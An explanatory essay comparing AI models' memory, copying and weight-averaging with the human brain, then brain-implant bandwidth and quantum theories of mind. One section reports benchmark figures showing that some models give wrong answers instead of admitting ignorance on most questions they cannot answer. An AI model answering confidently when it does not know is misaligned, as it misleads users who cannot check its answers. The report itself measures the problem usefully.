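In the table, Kimi K3's weight file is 22,000 times as large as Landauer's estimate of human memory, but the two figures measure different things. Landauer estimated what people demonstrably remember, while the file size is an upper limit on what the model could store. The synaptic totals are the equivalent limit for the brain, and they are 18 to 540 times as large as the file. The equivalent of Landauer's estimate would be what a model demonstrably remembers, which is less than its file could hold. Models do know more facts than any one person,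 and they seem to do so with less physical storage than a brain has, perhaps because developers train them on little besides text, while a brain also has to run a body.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including the user's request and the model's own reply so far. It is the closest thing a model has to working memory. Kimi K3's context window holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person 52 hours to read. When the session ends, its contents are lost unless the system saves them.

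The weights and the context have to be in memory close to the processor while the model runs. The best chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. One of NVIDIA's Rubin chips has 288 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes), and AMD's competing MI455X has 432 GB. A full rack has 20.7 terabytes (TB) from NVIDIA or 31 TB from AMD, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. Memory further from the chip holds more but takes longer to read. The table combines Hardwareluxx's figures for the two chips with those for slower memory in Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*, and includes an ordinary fast internet connection for scale.

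| Where the data is | Rate | Time to read 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, AMD MI455X | 23.3 TB a second | 12 milliseconds |
| High-bandwidth memory, NVIDIA Rubin | 19.2 TB a second | 15 milliseconds |
| Main memory of the accompanying Vera processor (up to 2 TB) | 1.2 TB a second | 0.24 seconds |
| Micron 9650 solid-state drive | 28 GB a second | 10 seconds |
| Internet connection of 1 gigabit a second | 0.125 GB a second | 38 minutes |

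Retrieval lets a model use documents stored outside its weights and context window. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It also converts the user's question into numbers, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and copies them into the context window. The document store can be as large as its owner likes. A person looking something up does much the same, but a model can take in fifty retrieved passages in the time a person needs to read one.

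### Waiting for data

The speed of memory access matters as much as the amount of memory. A Rubin chip reading at the rate in the table would have to do about 900 operations on every byte to reach its peak 8-bit speed. A model writing a single reply needs only about two operations per byte if each weight takes up one byte, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators get around this by generating hundreds of replies at once, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches for all of them.

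The speed at which a chip reads its memory also limits the speed of a single reply. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote 3,400 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's test, has 31 GB of weights at one byte each. One Rubin chip can read them 619 times a second, so it could write at most 619 tokens a second if it had to read all the weights for each token. Reaching 3,400 would require several chips sharing the weights, fewer bits per weight, or a way to get several tokens from each pass through the weights.

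Between June and September 2026, NVIDIA lowered the memory bandwidth figure used in this calculation without announcing it. Its product page now rates the chip's memory at 19.2 TB a second, down from 22, as TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports. The headline arithmetic speed stayed the same, but the chip's upper limit when running Gemma falls from 710 tokens a second to 619.

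Long contexts make the problem worse. As a model reads, it calculates two lists of numbers for each token at each of its layers, known as keys and values, and keeps them so that it can refer back to the token later. The memory this takes is

2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens.

A model with 60 layers, 1,024 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number needs 246 kilobytes of memory for each token. A single conversation of a million tokens needs 246 GB, most of a Rubin chip's memory. If the model has to read all of that for every new token, one chip can generate at most 78 tokens a second, not counting the time it takes to read the weights. Designers can compress or skip part of this record in several ways, at some risk of losing a detail that matters later.

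The brain avoids much of this traffic by storing memories in the synapses that do the processing. By Carlsmith's estimate, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If each signal uses a 4.7-bit strength, the brain in effect reads between 6 and 590 TB a second. A single Rubin chip is within that range, and a full rack is above it at 1,400 TB a second. The brain's memory bandwidth is substantial, but people can use very little of it to look things up deliberately.

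### Knowing when the answer isn't there

A large memory is less useful if the system can't tell what is in it. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

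These percentages cover only the questions a model didn't know the answer to, so they are not overall error rates. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 6% of all questions, and so would a model that knew only half the answers and guessed on 11% of the rest. The first model would be more useful to someone who can check its answers, but someone who can't might prefer the second, because it usually admits when it doesn't know.

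The spread between 4% and 59% is too wide for hardware to explain, since all four models run in large data centres with plenty of memory. It probably has more to do with how each company trains its models to handle uncertainty. People also misremember with confidence, but most have some sense of whether they have temporarily forgotten a name or never knew it.

Putting the fact into the context window helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. A model given a 300-page contract may answer from a clause that a later page cancels. Retrieval can also fail, because a search can return a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

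### Copying a trained model

Digital memory differs most from the brain's in that it can be copied. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral put the weights of its Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in October 2026. Before the release, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of that extra training without having to repeat it.

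Copying an AI model works like copying any other large file. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 1 TB, which takes a little over two hours to download at 1 gigabit a second. The downloader can confirm that the copy is exact by comparing a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. Reading the file from a fast solid-state drive takes 36 seconds, and four Rubin chips can hold it in memory with about 150 GB to spare.

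Many instances can share one set of weights, because each instance needs only its own context. At the rate worked out above, a context of 10,000 tokens takes 2.5 GB, so the spare memory on those four chips could hold about 60 instances. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips and 12 petabytes (12,000 TB) of high-bandwidth memory. That site could hold 10,000 copies of the weights and 600,000 instances, although the instances might have to share processor time.

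An operator can also stop an instance halfway through a task, save its context to a drive and give the chips to somebody else. Loading the context again lets the instance carry on from the same word. If the work has gone wrong, the operator can go back to an earlier save, or start twenty instances from it and have each try a different approach. A person can keep good notes and sleep on a problem, but can't return to the state of mind they were in before they had the wrong idea. (Whether an emulated person could do so is a question about machine hardware, and quantum memories, which nobody can copy freely, follow different rules.)

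Each new human expert costs as much to train as the last. Sotala cites an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise a child to 18 in the United States, at prices from around 2010, and university and professional training add to that. The first copy of a leading AI model costs far more than any education, but its owner pays for it only once. After that, hardware limits the number of copies. According to Sotala, adding copies is profitable until the next one would earn less than it costs to run.

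Books already let people copy knowledge cheaply, and a good textbook has reached more students than any teacher could. But every reader still has to learn the material, and buying a book on surgery doesn't make someone a surgeon. When a model that can write software is copied, each copy can write software without having to learn how.

### Pooling what the copies learn

Instances that start out identical soon differ, because each gets different tasks and most models choose their words partly at random. The simpler of the two main ways to combine what they have learned is to share data. Each instance records what it tried and what worked. The developer then trains the next version on the best records and replaces every copy with it. Instances can also share notes through a common store without retraining.

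The other way is to combine changes to the weights. Suppose that *n* copies start with the same weights *w*, and that training on its own data would change copy *i* by Δᵢ. The pooled model is

*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*.

Copies of a model can combine what they learn from different data by averaging their weights. If each copy takes a single small training step of the standard kind on an equal amount of data, the result is the same as one model learning from all the data together. Developers routinely train large models this way across thousands of chips. Averaging works less well when the copies have trained separately for a long time, because their weights may have drifted into different arrangements, and the average of two good arrangements can be worse than either. Unrelated models cannot pool their weights this way.

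The connections between machines matter here too. At two bytes per number, a full set of changes to a trillion weights takes up 2 TB. Rubin chips linked inside a rack could transfer that in a second or two, while the internet connection in the table would take more than four hours. People can't share learning this way at any speed, because no two brains have the same wiring, so changes in them can't be averaged. A surgeon who has found a better way to close a wound has to describe or demonstrate it, and other surgeons then have to practise it.

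### What a thousand copies add

A thousand copies are not worth a thousand experts if they all make the same mistakes. The effect on a simple estimate is easy to calculate. If each copy's error has variance σ² (a measure of spread) and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over *n* copies is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*).

If the copies' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging a thousand copies cuts the variance by a factor of a thousand, but at ρ = 0.5 a thousand copies do no better than two independent estimators, and a million would hardly improve on that. Copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their errors are probably highly correlated on questions where the model is weak. A document that misleads one copy may well mislead the rest. Human experts have often read the same textbooks, but they have had different teachers and made different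 mistakes. An operator can reduce the problem by mixing models from several companies or giving copies different evidence, though this makes pooling harder.

Coordination takes time as well. Ten agents (instances that take actions on their own) have 45 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500. A coordinator can reduce the number of conversations, but it then has to read the agents' reports. If a thousand agents each send 1,000 tokens, one round of reports fills Kimi K3's context window. Adding layers of middle managers solves this, as it does in a company, but their summaries leave things out.

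A simple model shows how a group can become too large. Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of work that agents can divide among themselves and 5 hours that must happen in order, and that each agent adds 6 minutes of coordination. The time for *n* agents is then

5 + 1,000 / *n* + 0.1 × *n* hours.

One agent needs 1,005 hours to finish the project, and 100 agents need 25. With 1,000 agents it takes 106 hours, over four times as long as with 100, because nearly all the time is spent on coordination. These numbers are invented, and software may reduce coordination time far below 6 minutes per agent, but if each agent adds any fixed amount of it, adding more agents will eventually slow the project down.

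Some of the largest AI projects of 2026 fit this pattern. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another run found nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, checked them and drafted repairs. A third produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. Work like this divides into many pieces, and tests or proof checkers can catch a good share of the errors. But these totals are for whole projects and don't measure how much the hundredth agent added to the work of the first ten. Measuring that would require giving the same task and the same total computing budget to groups of different sizes and to a single agent.

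Most deployed models have trouble learning as they go. Their weights stay fixed between updates, so whatever an instance works out during a task lasts only as long as its context or its notes. Training on new material can damage older skills, which is one reason developers update models in batches and test them before release. A nurse who hears on Monday that the ward has moved its insulin to another fridge will usually go to the right fridge on Tuesday. An AI assistant will do so only if the system saved a note and retrieves it at the right moment, although one note can be enough for every copy in the hospital.

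## The link between a brain and a computer

A person can rent the same chips and buy the same drives as an AI company, but still has to take in the machines' output through the eyes or ears and give instructions with the voice or fingers. Some AI developers hope to replace this slow connection with an implant, so that people could share in a machine's memory and processing instead of competing with it.

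Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and also owns an AI business, has said that Neuralink's long-term aim is to bring people and AI closer together by increasing bandwidth. He said in 2024 that an AI communicating at terabits a second would find a human intolerably slow, and compared it to "talking to a tree", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He expected implants to reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. In October 2026 he wrote that the implants' output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", in a post quoted in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

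Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded a rival company called Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's goal as safe interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" that combine biology, devices and AI. Merge Labs raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Its name resembles "the Merge", a phrase that people in Silicon Valley already used. Vance's *The Merge* defines the phrase as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

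These plans assume that the connection is what limits people. Testing this assumption requires measuring how much information people send and receive now.

### Measuring an information rate

An information rate is the number of bits of meaningful choice that pass through a channel each second. For typing, it is the number of characters per second multiplied by the number of bits per character. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the example of an expert who types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second:

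2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The figure of one bit per character is low because English is very predictable. After "Thank yo", almost everybody knows which letter comes next, so that letter carries almost no information. Typists rely on this predictability too, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. If a typist were equally likely to press any of 30 keys, each keystroke would carry log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits, and ten keystrokes a second would carry 49 bits a second. Differences in how hard typists press the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

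Estimates of the information rate depend on how much predictability they take into account. By the same method, a narrator speaking 160 words a minute produces 13 bits a second, or about 5 bits per word. Zheng and Meister also list a study of 17 languages that put speech at 39 bits a second. At the narrator's pace, that would be about 15 bits per word, probably because the study made less allowance for context. Rates calculated in different ways can therefore differ by a factor of three for the same activity.

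### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in activities that have little to do with language. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes 65 bits. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking and 7.3 seconds turning, or 11.8 bits a second for looking and 8.9 for turning. If slow fingers were the main obstacle, the rate for looking should have been much higher than the rate for turning.

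A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and professional players of the computer game StarCraft act at about 10. Estimates are higher for reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, and for recognising objects, at 30 to 50. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives an estimate of only 3 to 4 for the control of attention and decisions. Ten bits a second is a round number for a range of about 3 to 50, all of which is far below a kilobit a second.

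The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second. One eye has 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister use 1 billion bits a second as the figure for the senses, which is 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The retina then compresses the signal, and the million fibres of the optic nerve carry at most about 100 million bits a second to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a lower estimate for the optic nerve of about 10 million bits a second, which is still a million times the rate of behaviour.

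Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink device at about 10 bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone. They call the feeling of having much more to express than one can get out "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and mistakes this for having all of them at once.

Nobody knows why the limit is so low. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies, yet people follow only one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider one move at a time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. That may be too pessimistic, since engineers might find a way around it once someone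 discovers its cause. But if the limit is in the brain's central decision-making, a faster connection to the outside world will not remove it.

### What the figure leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of their comment, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Someone who trips on a kerb makes dozens of muscle adjustments before noticing the trip. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which are what people would want to share with an AI. His objection matters more for controlling an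 artificial arm, whether it replaces a natural one or perhaps adds a third.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates that movement might add 465 bits a second. He takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions and records them ten times a second. This is probably too high, for the same reason that counting the keys on a keyboard overestimates the information in typing. Successive positions are partly predictable, since a bent knee will usually still be bent a tenth of a second later.

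Angle mostly accepts the low figure for decisions. He writes that a 1959 modem running at 100 bits a second could transmit everything a person decides to do. His main reply is that a fast implant is still worth having, because it may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find out which word its user wants to say. Similarly, a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read a number plate, although the number takes up only a few bytes. He also argues that people value experience as well as results. For example, a blind person who hears "It's a cat" gets the useful information without the experience of seeing the cat.

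These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, even considering that Angle sells one. But they aren't evidence that a fast implant would make a healthy person think faster. Angle himself writes that increasing sensory input is unlikely to raise people's cognitive throughput.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, July 2026) is the most careful discussion of what more bandwidth could achieve. Jiang distinguishes how much brain activity an implant records, how many brain states software can tell apart, and how quickly a person decides what to express. More electrodes directly increase only the amount recorded. The brain prepares many words that a speaker then rejects, so a device that transmitted all of them would express things its user had decided not to say. Someone has to choose or confirm what is sent, and that takes time. Jiang expects large gains at first, as implants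 bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, followed by diminishing returns.

But Jiang also points out that every measurement of the 10-bit limit comes from people using their natural bodies. These measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that the body never expresses. The obvious test would be whether a person with an implant can communicate much faster than any able-bodied person.

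### How fast are implants?

Neuralink's best results so far are for moving a cursor. In a common test, one square in a grid lights up and the person has to click on it. With *N* squares, researchers usually calculate the rate as

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds.

With 900 squares, each correct click is worth 9.8 bits.

In 2017 three people with implants wired to an external computer reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. By that July he had reached 9.51 bits a second with only about 15% of the electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость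 выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, which the company said was better than most people without impaired movement can do.

Neuralink's participants may therefore have begun to exceed normal ability, though only at moving a cursor. The company estimates that able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, and by January 2026 a participant named Nick had passed 10 in his first week. The October record is 13% above the top of the range. But this compares one person's best result with other people's typical results, and a keen gamer with a mouse might well do better. Scores also depend on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, ordinary mouse users managed only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a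 second on a different pointing task. Because the computer chooses which square to light up, these tests measure how quickly people can aim, which is only a small part of what they would need to exchange ideas with an AI.

The best rate rose by 19% in a little over two years, from Arbaugh's result to the new record. A megabit a second is about 88,000 times the new record. Zheng and Meister would predict this slow growth near the level of a healthy hand, although the test may be partly responsible, since nobody can click on a square before seeing it.

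Typing with an implant is still slower than typing by hand. The BrainGate research group reported in March 2026 that two people with paralysis had typed at home by trying to move their fingers. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* explains that each key corresponded to moving one of ten fingers up, down or into a curl, which gave 30 combinations. Software worked out the intended letters from signals in the motor cortex, and a language model corrected likely errors. One participant, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other, who had the nerve disease ALS and could no longer speak, reached 47 characters a minute. The faster participant could calibrate the system with as few as 30 practice sentences. But it needs recalibrating before each use, which study co-author Daniel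 Rubin, in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, compares to tuning a musical instrument every day.

Decoding speech is faster. The user tries to say a sentence, and software turns the resulting brain activity into text or a synthetic voice. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares Neuralink's first speech results with those of university teams. In 2023, a Stanford group decoded 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of them wrong. That year a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached 78 words a minute, with a median of 25% wrong according to Scientific American. In October 2026, Neuralink announced that a person with ALS had reached 75 words a minute, with 5.8% wrong, in the first week after the implant. Counting only correct words, Neuralink's rate is about 71 a minute and UCSF's is about 59.

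The table converts the speeds to bits by assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, and it ignores errors. Its figure for Neuralink's typing comes from Tesla North.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, slower participant | 9 | 0.8 |
| BrainGate typing, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing with imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
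| Stanford speech decoding | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech decoding | 75 | 6.3 |
| UCSF speech decoding | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator | 160 | 13 |

All the implants in the table restore an ability lost to illness or injury, and the fastest is about half as fast as a narrator. That speed is an enormous gain for someone who could not speak, but no improvement for someone who can. Neuralink's speech result comes from a single participant. The trial is due to enrol about six people, mainly to check whether the surgery and device are safe over 12 months, according to iFeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The company hasn't said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, or whether the person was reading from a prepared text.

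The most impressive evidence that a speech implant works in daily life comes from the University of California, Davis. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used one at home for 19 months, for more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences. He can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). If his sentences averaged ten words, he produced less than 1 bit a second over those 3,800 hours, because people spend much of a conversation listening or thinking. People who can speak normally are also silent for most of the day, and a faster channel would not help them during those hours.

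A company called Paradromics measured a much higher rate, over 200 bits a second, but in sheep. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes how researchers played sequences of tones and used an implant in the auditory cortex to identify the tones the sheep heard. The delay at that rate was 56 milliseconds, and with an 11-millisecond delay the rate was still over 100 bits a second. The implant had been in place for more than ten months, so the result is good evidence that the hardware can last and can carry more information per second than human speech. But the sheep didn't choose the tones, so the experiment shows how fast a device can read what someone else has put into a brain. For enhancement, the question is how fast a person could decide what to send. If the hardware already has capacity to spare, that decision is more likely to be the bottleneck.

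### Getting more from each bit

A slow link matters less when the computer needs only a short instruction. In a recent test, a participant in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's AI business that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one person has tried this prototype and that the company has published no figures for its speed or reliability. But the principle is sound, because a ten-word request carries perhaps 50 bits and can start several hours of work.

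An able-bodied person can get the same benefit by typing the request. Most of the thinking also happens in the AI, so this is more a way to use a machine than to enhance a mind. The person does more of the thinking if they have to read the results and decide what to do next, but the machine may then spend most of its time waiting for them, as Amdahl's law implies.

AI can also guess what a user means from a few weak signals, and OpenAI expects Merge Labs to rely on this. Autocomplete already works in a similar way. If a user thinks of "meet" and the system quickly writes a polite email suggesting Thursday, the user has chosen only a small part of the message. Counting every word as the user's output would greatly overstate how fast the user can communicate.

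### Writing into the brain

Sending information into the brain raises different problems, because the eyes and ears are already very fast. Implants are most clearly useful when these are damaged. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, have given many deaf people useful hearing. Implants for sight have done much worse. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. In January 2026 Neuralink was waiting for permission to test Blindsight, a device that stimulates the visual cortex directly. Tesla North reports that its first images should look like early Atari graphics. Musk hopes that later versions will surpass natural sight and show infrared or radar, although sighted people can already view infrared and radar images on a screen.

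Bostrom's more basic objection in *Superintelligence* was that sending the brain more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at understanding it. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual cortex that is highly specialised for interpreting them. He also thought that people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without the risks of surgery.

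Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue that a screen already delivers information faster than people can use it, and that the hard part is understanding what it shows.

A screen already delivers information far faster than a person can take it in. An ordinary high-definition screen shows about 2 million pixels, each with 24 bits of colour, 60 times a second. That is about 3 billion bits a second, 30 times the most that Zheng and Meister think an optic nerve can carry. Someone reading text on the screen takes in perhaps 45 bits a second at best, and comprehension suffers above that rate. People can make modest gains by speeding things up, as Musk does when he listens to podcasts at one and a half to two times normal speed. But the screen can display a page of difficult mathematics in a sixtieth of a second, and a student may then need a week to understand it. An implant that delivered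 the same page in a millionth of a second would save the student almost no time.

An implant could still save time in other ways. Suppose someone looks up 100 facts a day, and an implant cuts each search from ten seconds to two. That would save about 13 minutes a day, and the person would lose their train of thought less often. This would be convenient, but a good earpiece might provide most of the benefit.

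The screens argument applies less well to an implant that changed the brain directly, so that a person knew something without having to learn it. The difficulty is that each brain develops its own way of storing ideas, as Bostrom pointed out. An implant that taught someone the Portuguese word for "harbour" would need to find the right few synapses among 10¹⁴ or more, and they would be different in another person's brain.

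Skills are harder still, because much of a skill depends on the body. In Jiang's example, copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex would help someone play the piano only if it also suited the learner's hands, muscles, senses and usual mistakes. Learning to ride a bicycle means making small errors and correcting them until the rider's movements suit the bicycle and the road. Stimulation might speed up this practice with better feedback, and Jiang cites research in which artificial touch signals to the brain improved a person's control of a robotic arm. That would still be far from downloading a skill instantly. Jiang doesn't try to settle whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain, so uploading knowledge remains an open possibility in principle. But electrodes that restore touch or sight don't bring it much closer, because the brain still has to make sense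 of the signals.

### Computing a lot and saying little

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks that the narrow channel has shaped human intelligence itself. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, starts from a ratio he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth.

Lawrence assumes that a person performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly what a full simulation of the brain might need, and communicates at about 100 bits a second. The ratio of computation to communication is 10¹⁶. A desktop computer of the time could perform about 10¹⁰ operations a second and communicate at 10⁹ bits a second, a ratio of only 10. He compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, and a computer to a go-kart with a small engine but sensible tyres.

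Lawrence's figures for people and computers aren't quite comparable, because they count a person's meaningful choices but a computer's raw data. The typing method can be applied to both. For a person, Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and an output of 10 bits a second give a ratio of 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit. Gemma 4 31B, at 3,400 tokens a second, writes about 2,550 words a second, or nearly 13,000 bits. It uses about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so its ratio is about 1.6×10¹⁰. The person's ratio is still about 6,000 times larger, but this is much less than Lawrence's factor of 10¹⁵.

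Lawrence gives an example of how people manage with so little communication. Someone comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows her mother has died. Almost no information has passed between them, but each knows enough about the other to fill in the rest. Lawrence suggests that complex human thought developed because people needed to make the most of such a limited channel. The argument about abstractions that Genewein and colleagues attribute to him builds on this idea.

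Musk accepts part of this. He told Lex Fridman that having to compress an idea into a few words may help people work out what matters most. With a faster link, he said, they would probably become "far more verbose". He compared this to software, which grew bloated as memory became cheap, but said people still prefer the computer with more memory.

Lawrence presents his account as speculation, and it would be hard to test. Even if a narrow channel shaped human thought over many generations, an adult who got a faster channel would not suddenly forget how to summarise. The effect might be greater on children who grew up with such a link and seldom had to put a feeling or a half-formed idea into words. They might understand one another very well but find it hard to explain themselves to anyone without an implant.

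## Quantum computing as an enhancement of the mind

For some calculations, a quantum computer would be far faster than any ordinary computer. It would also suit a link between brain and machine that carries little data, because its user may wait hours for a single number. This makes it attractive to people who want to keep up with AI. However, writers on quantum physics and the mind often confuse three largely unrelated ideas. Some physicists think that the brain already uses quantum effects. Some psychologists use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe human judgment, without claiming anything about the brain's physics. Engineers could also, in principle, connect a person to a quantum computer, and only this third idea would give anyone new hardware.

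### Quantum effects in the brain

A very small object, such as an electron or an atomic nucleus, can be in a superposition, which is a combination of two states. Two such objects can also be entangled, so that measurements on them agree more closely than any ordinary shared cause would allow. Both conditions are easily disturbed. If a molecule bounces off an object that is in a superposition of two places, the way it bounces carries away information about where the object is, which in effect forces the object into one place. This process is called decoherence. Builders of quantum computers limit it by isolating their qubits and often by cooling them to near absolute zero, whereas a brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions.

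The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed in the 1990s that neurons do quantum computation all the same. Penrose had argued that human understanding includes something no algorithm can reproduce, and he looked for it in the way superpositions end, which he attributes to gravity. Hameroff supplied a location, the microtubules. These are hollow tubes about 24 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide that help cells keep their shape, and their walls consist of a protein called tubulin. In the theory, many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two shapes together, which collapses by itself after a time

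*t* = ħ / *E*,

where ħ is a tiny constant of quantum physics and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements of matter. Each collapse counts as a moment of conscious experience. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, the original version had a collapse every 25 milliseconds, which would take 2×10¹⁰ tubulins, or a few thousand neurons' worth. A later version allows collapses after 10⁻⁷ seconds, with one ten-thousandth of all the tubulin in the brain taking part each time.

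In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once, and collisions with other ions or with water would end this within 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a microtubule he got 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take far longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second, so on these figures the brain follows classical physics, the ordinary rules of large objects. Tegmark also argued that even a long-lived hidden quantum process would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons.

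In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about firing neurons, which the theory doesn't rely on, but disputed his figure for microtubules. Tegmark had modelled an electrical disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In the theory, each atomic nucleus is in two places only about its own width apart, a distance some ten million times smaller. They also noted that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what experiments show. With their corrections, a microtubule could stay in superposition for up to a ten-thousandth of a second, or up to a tenth of a second if ordered water and gel around it protected it enough. *Quantum Models of Mind* repeats the calculation with another value for tubulin's electrical properties and gets a much shorter time.

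| Estimate | Seconds before decoherence |
|---|---|
| Firing neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule (*Quantum Models of Mind*) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Microtubule, judged from recent experiments (Ma and Wang) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Microtubule, corrected model (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Microtubule with ordered water and gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

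Estimates for the same microtubules differ by a factor of up to a trillion, so measurements are more useful than further calculations. In the best-known experiment, light energy spread about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules in a dish, further than simple hopping between molecules easily explains. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane cut the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. The result is suggestive because anaesthetics also remove consciousness. But the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres, and the theory needs billions of these units to act together.

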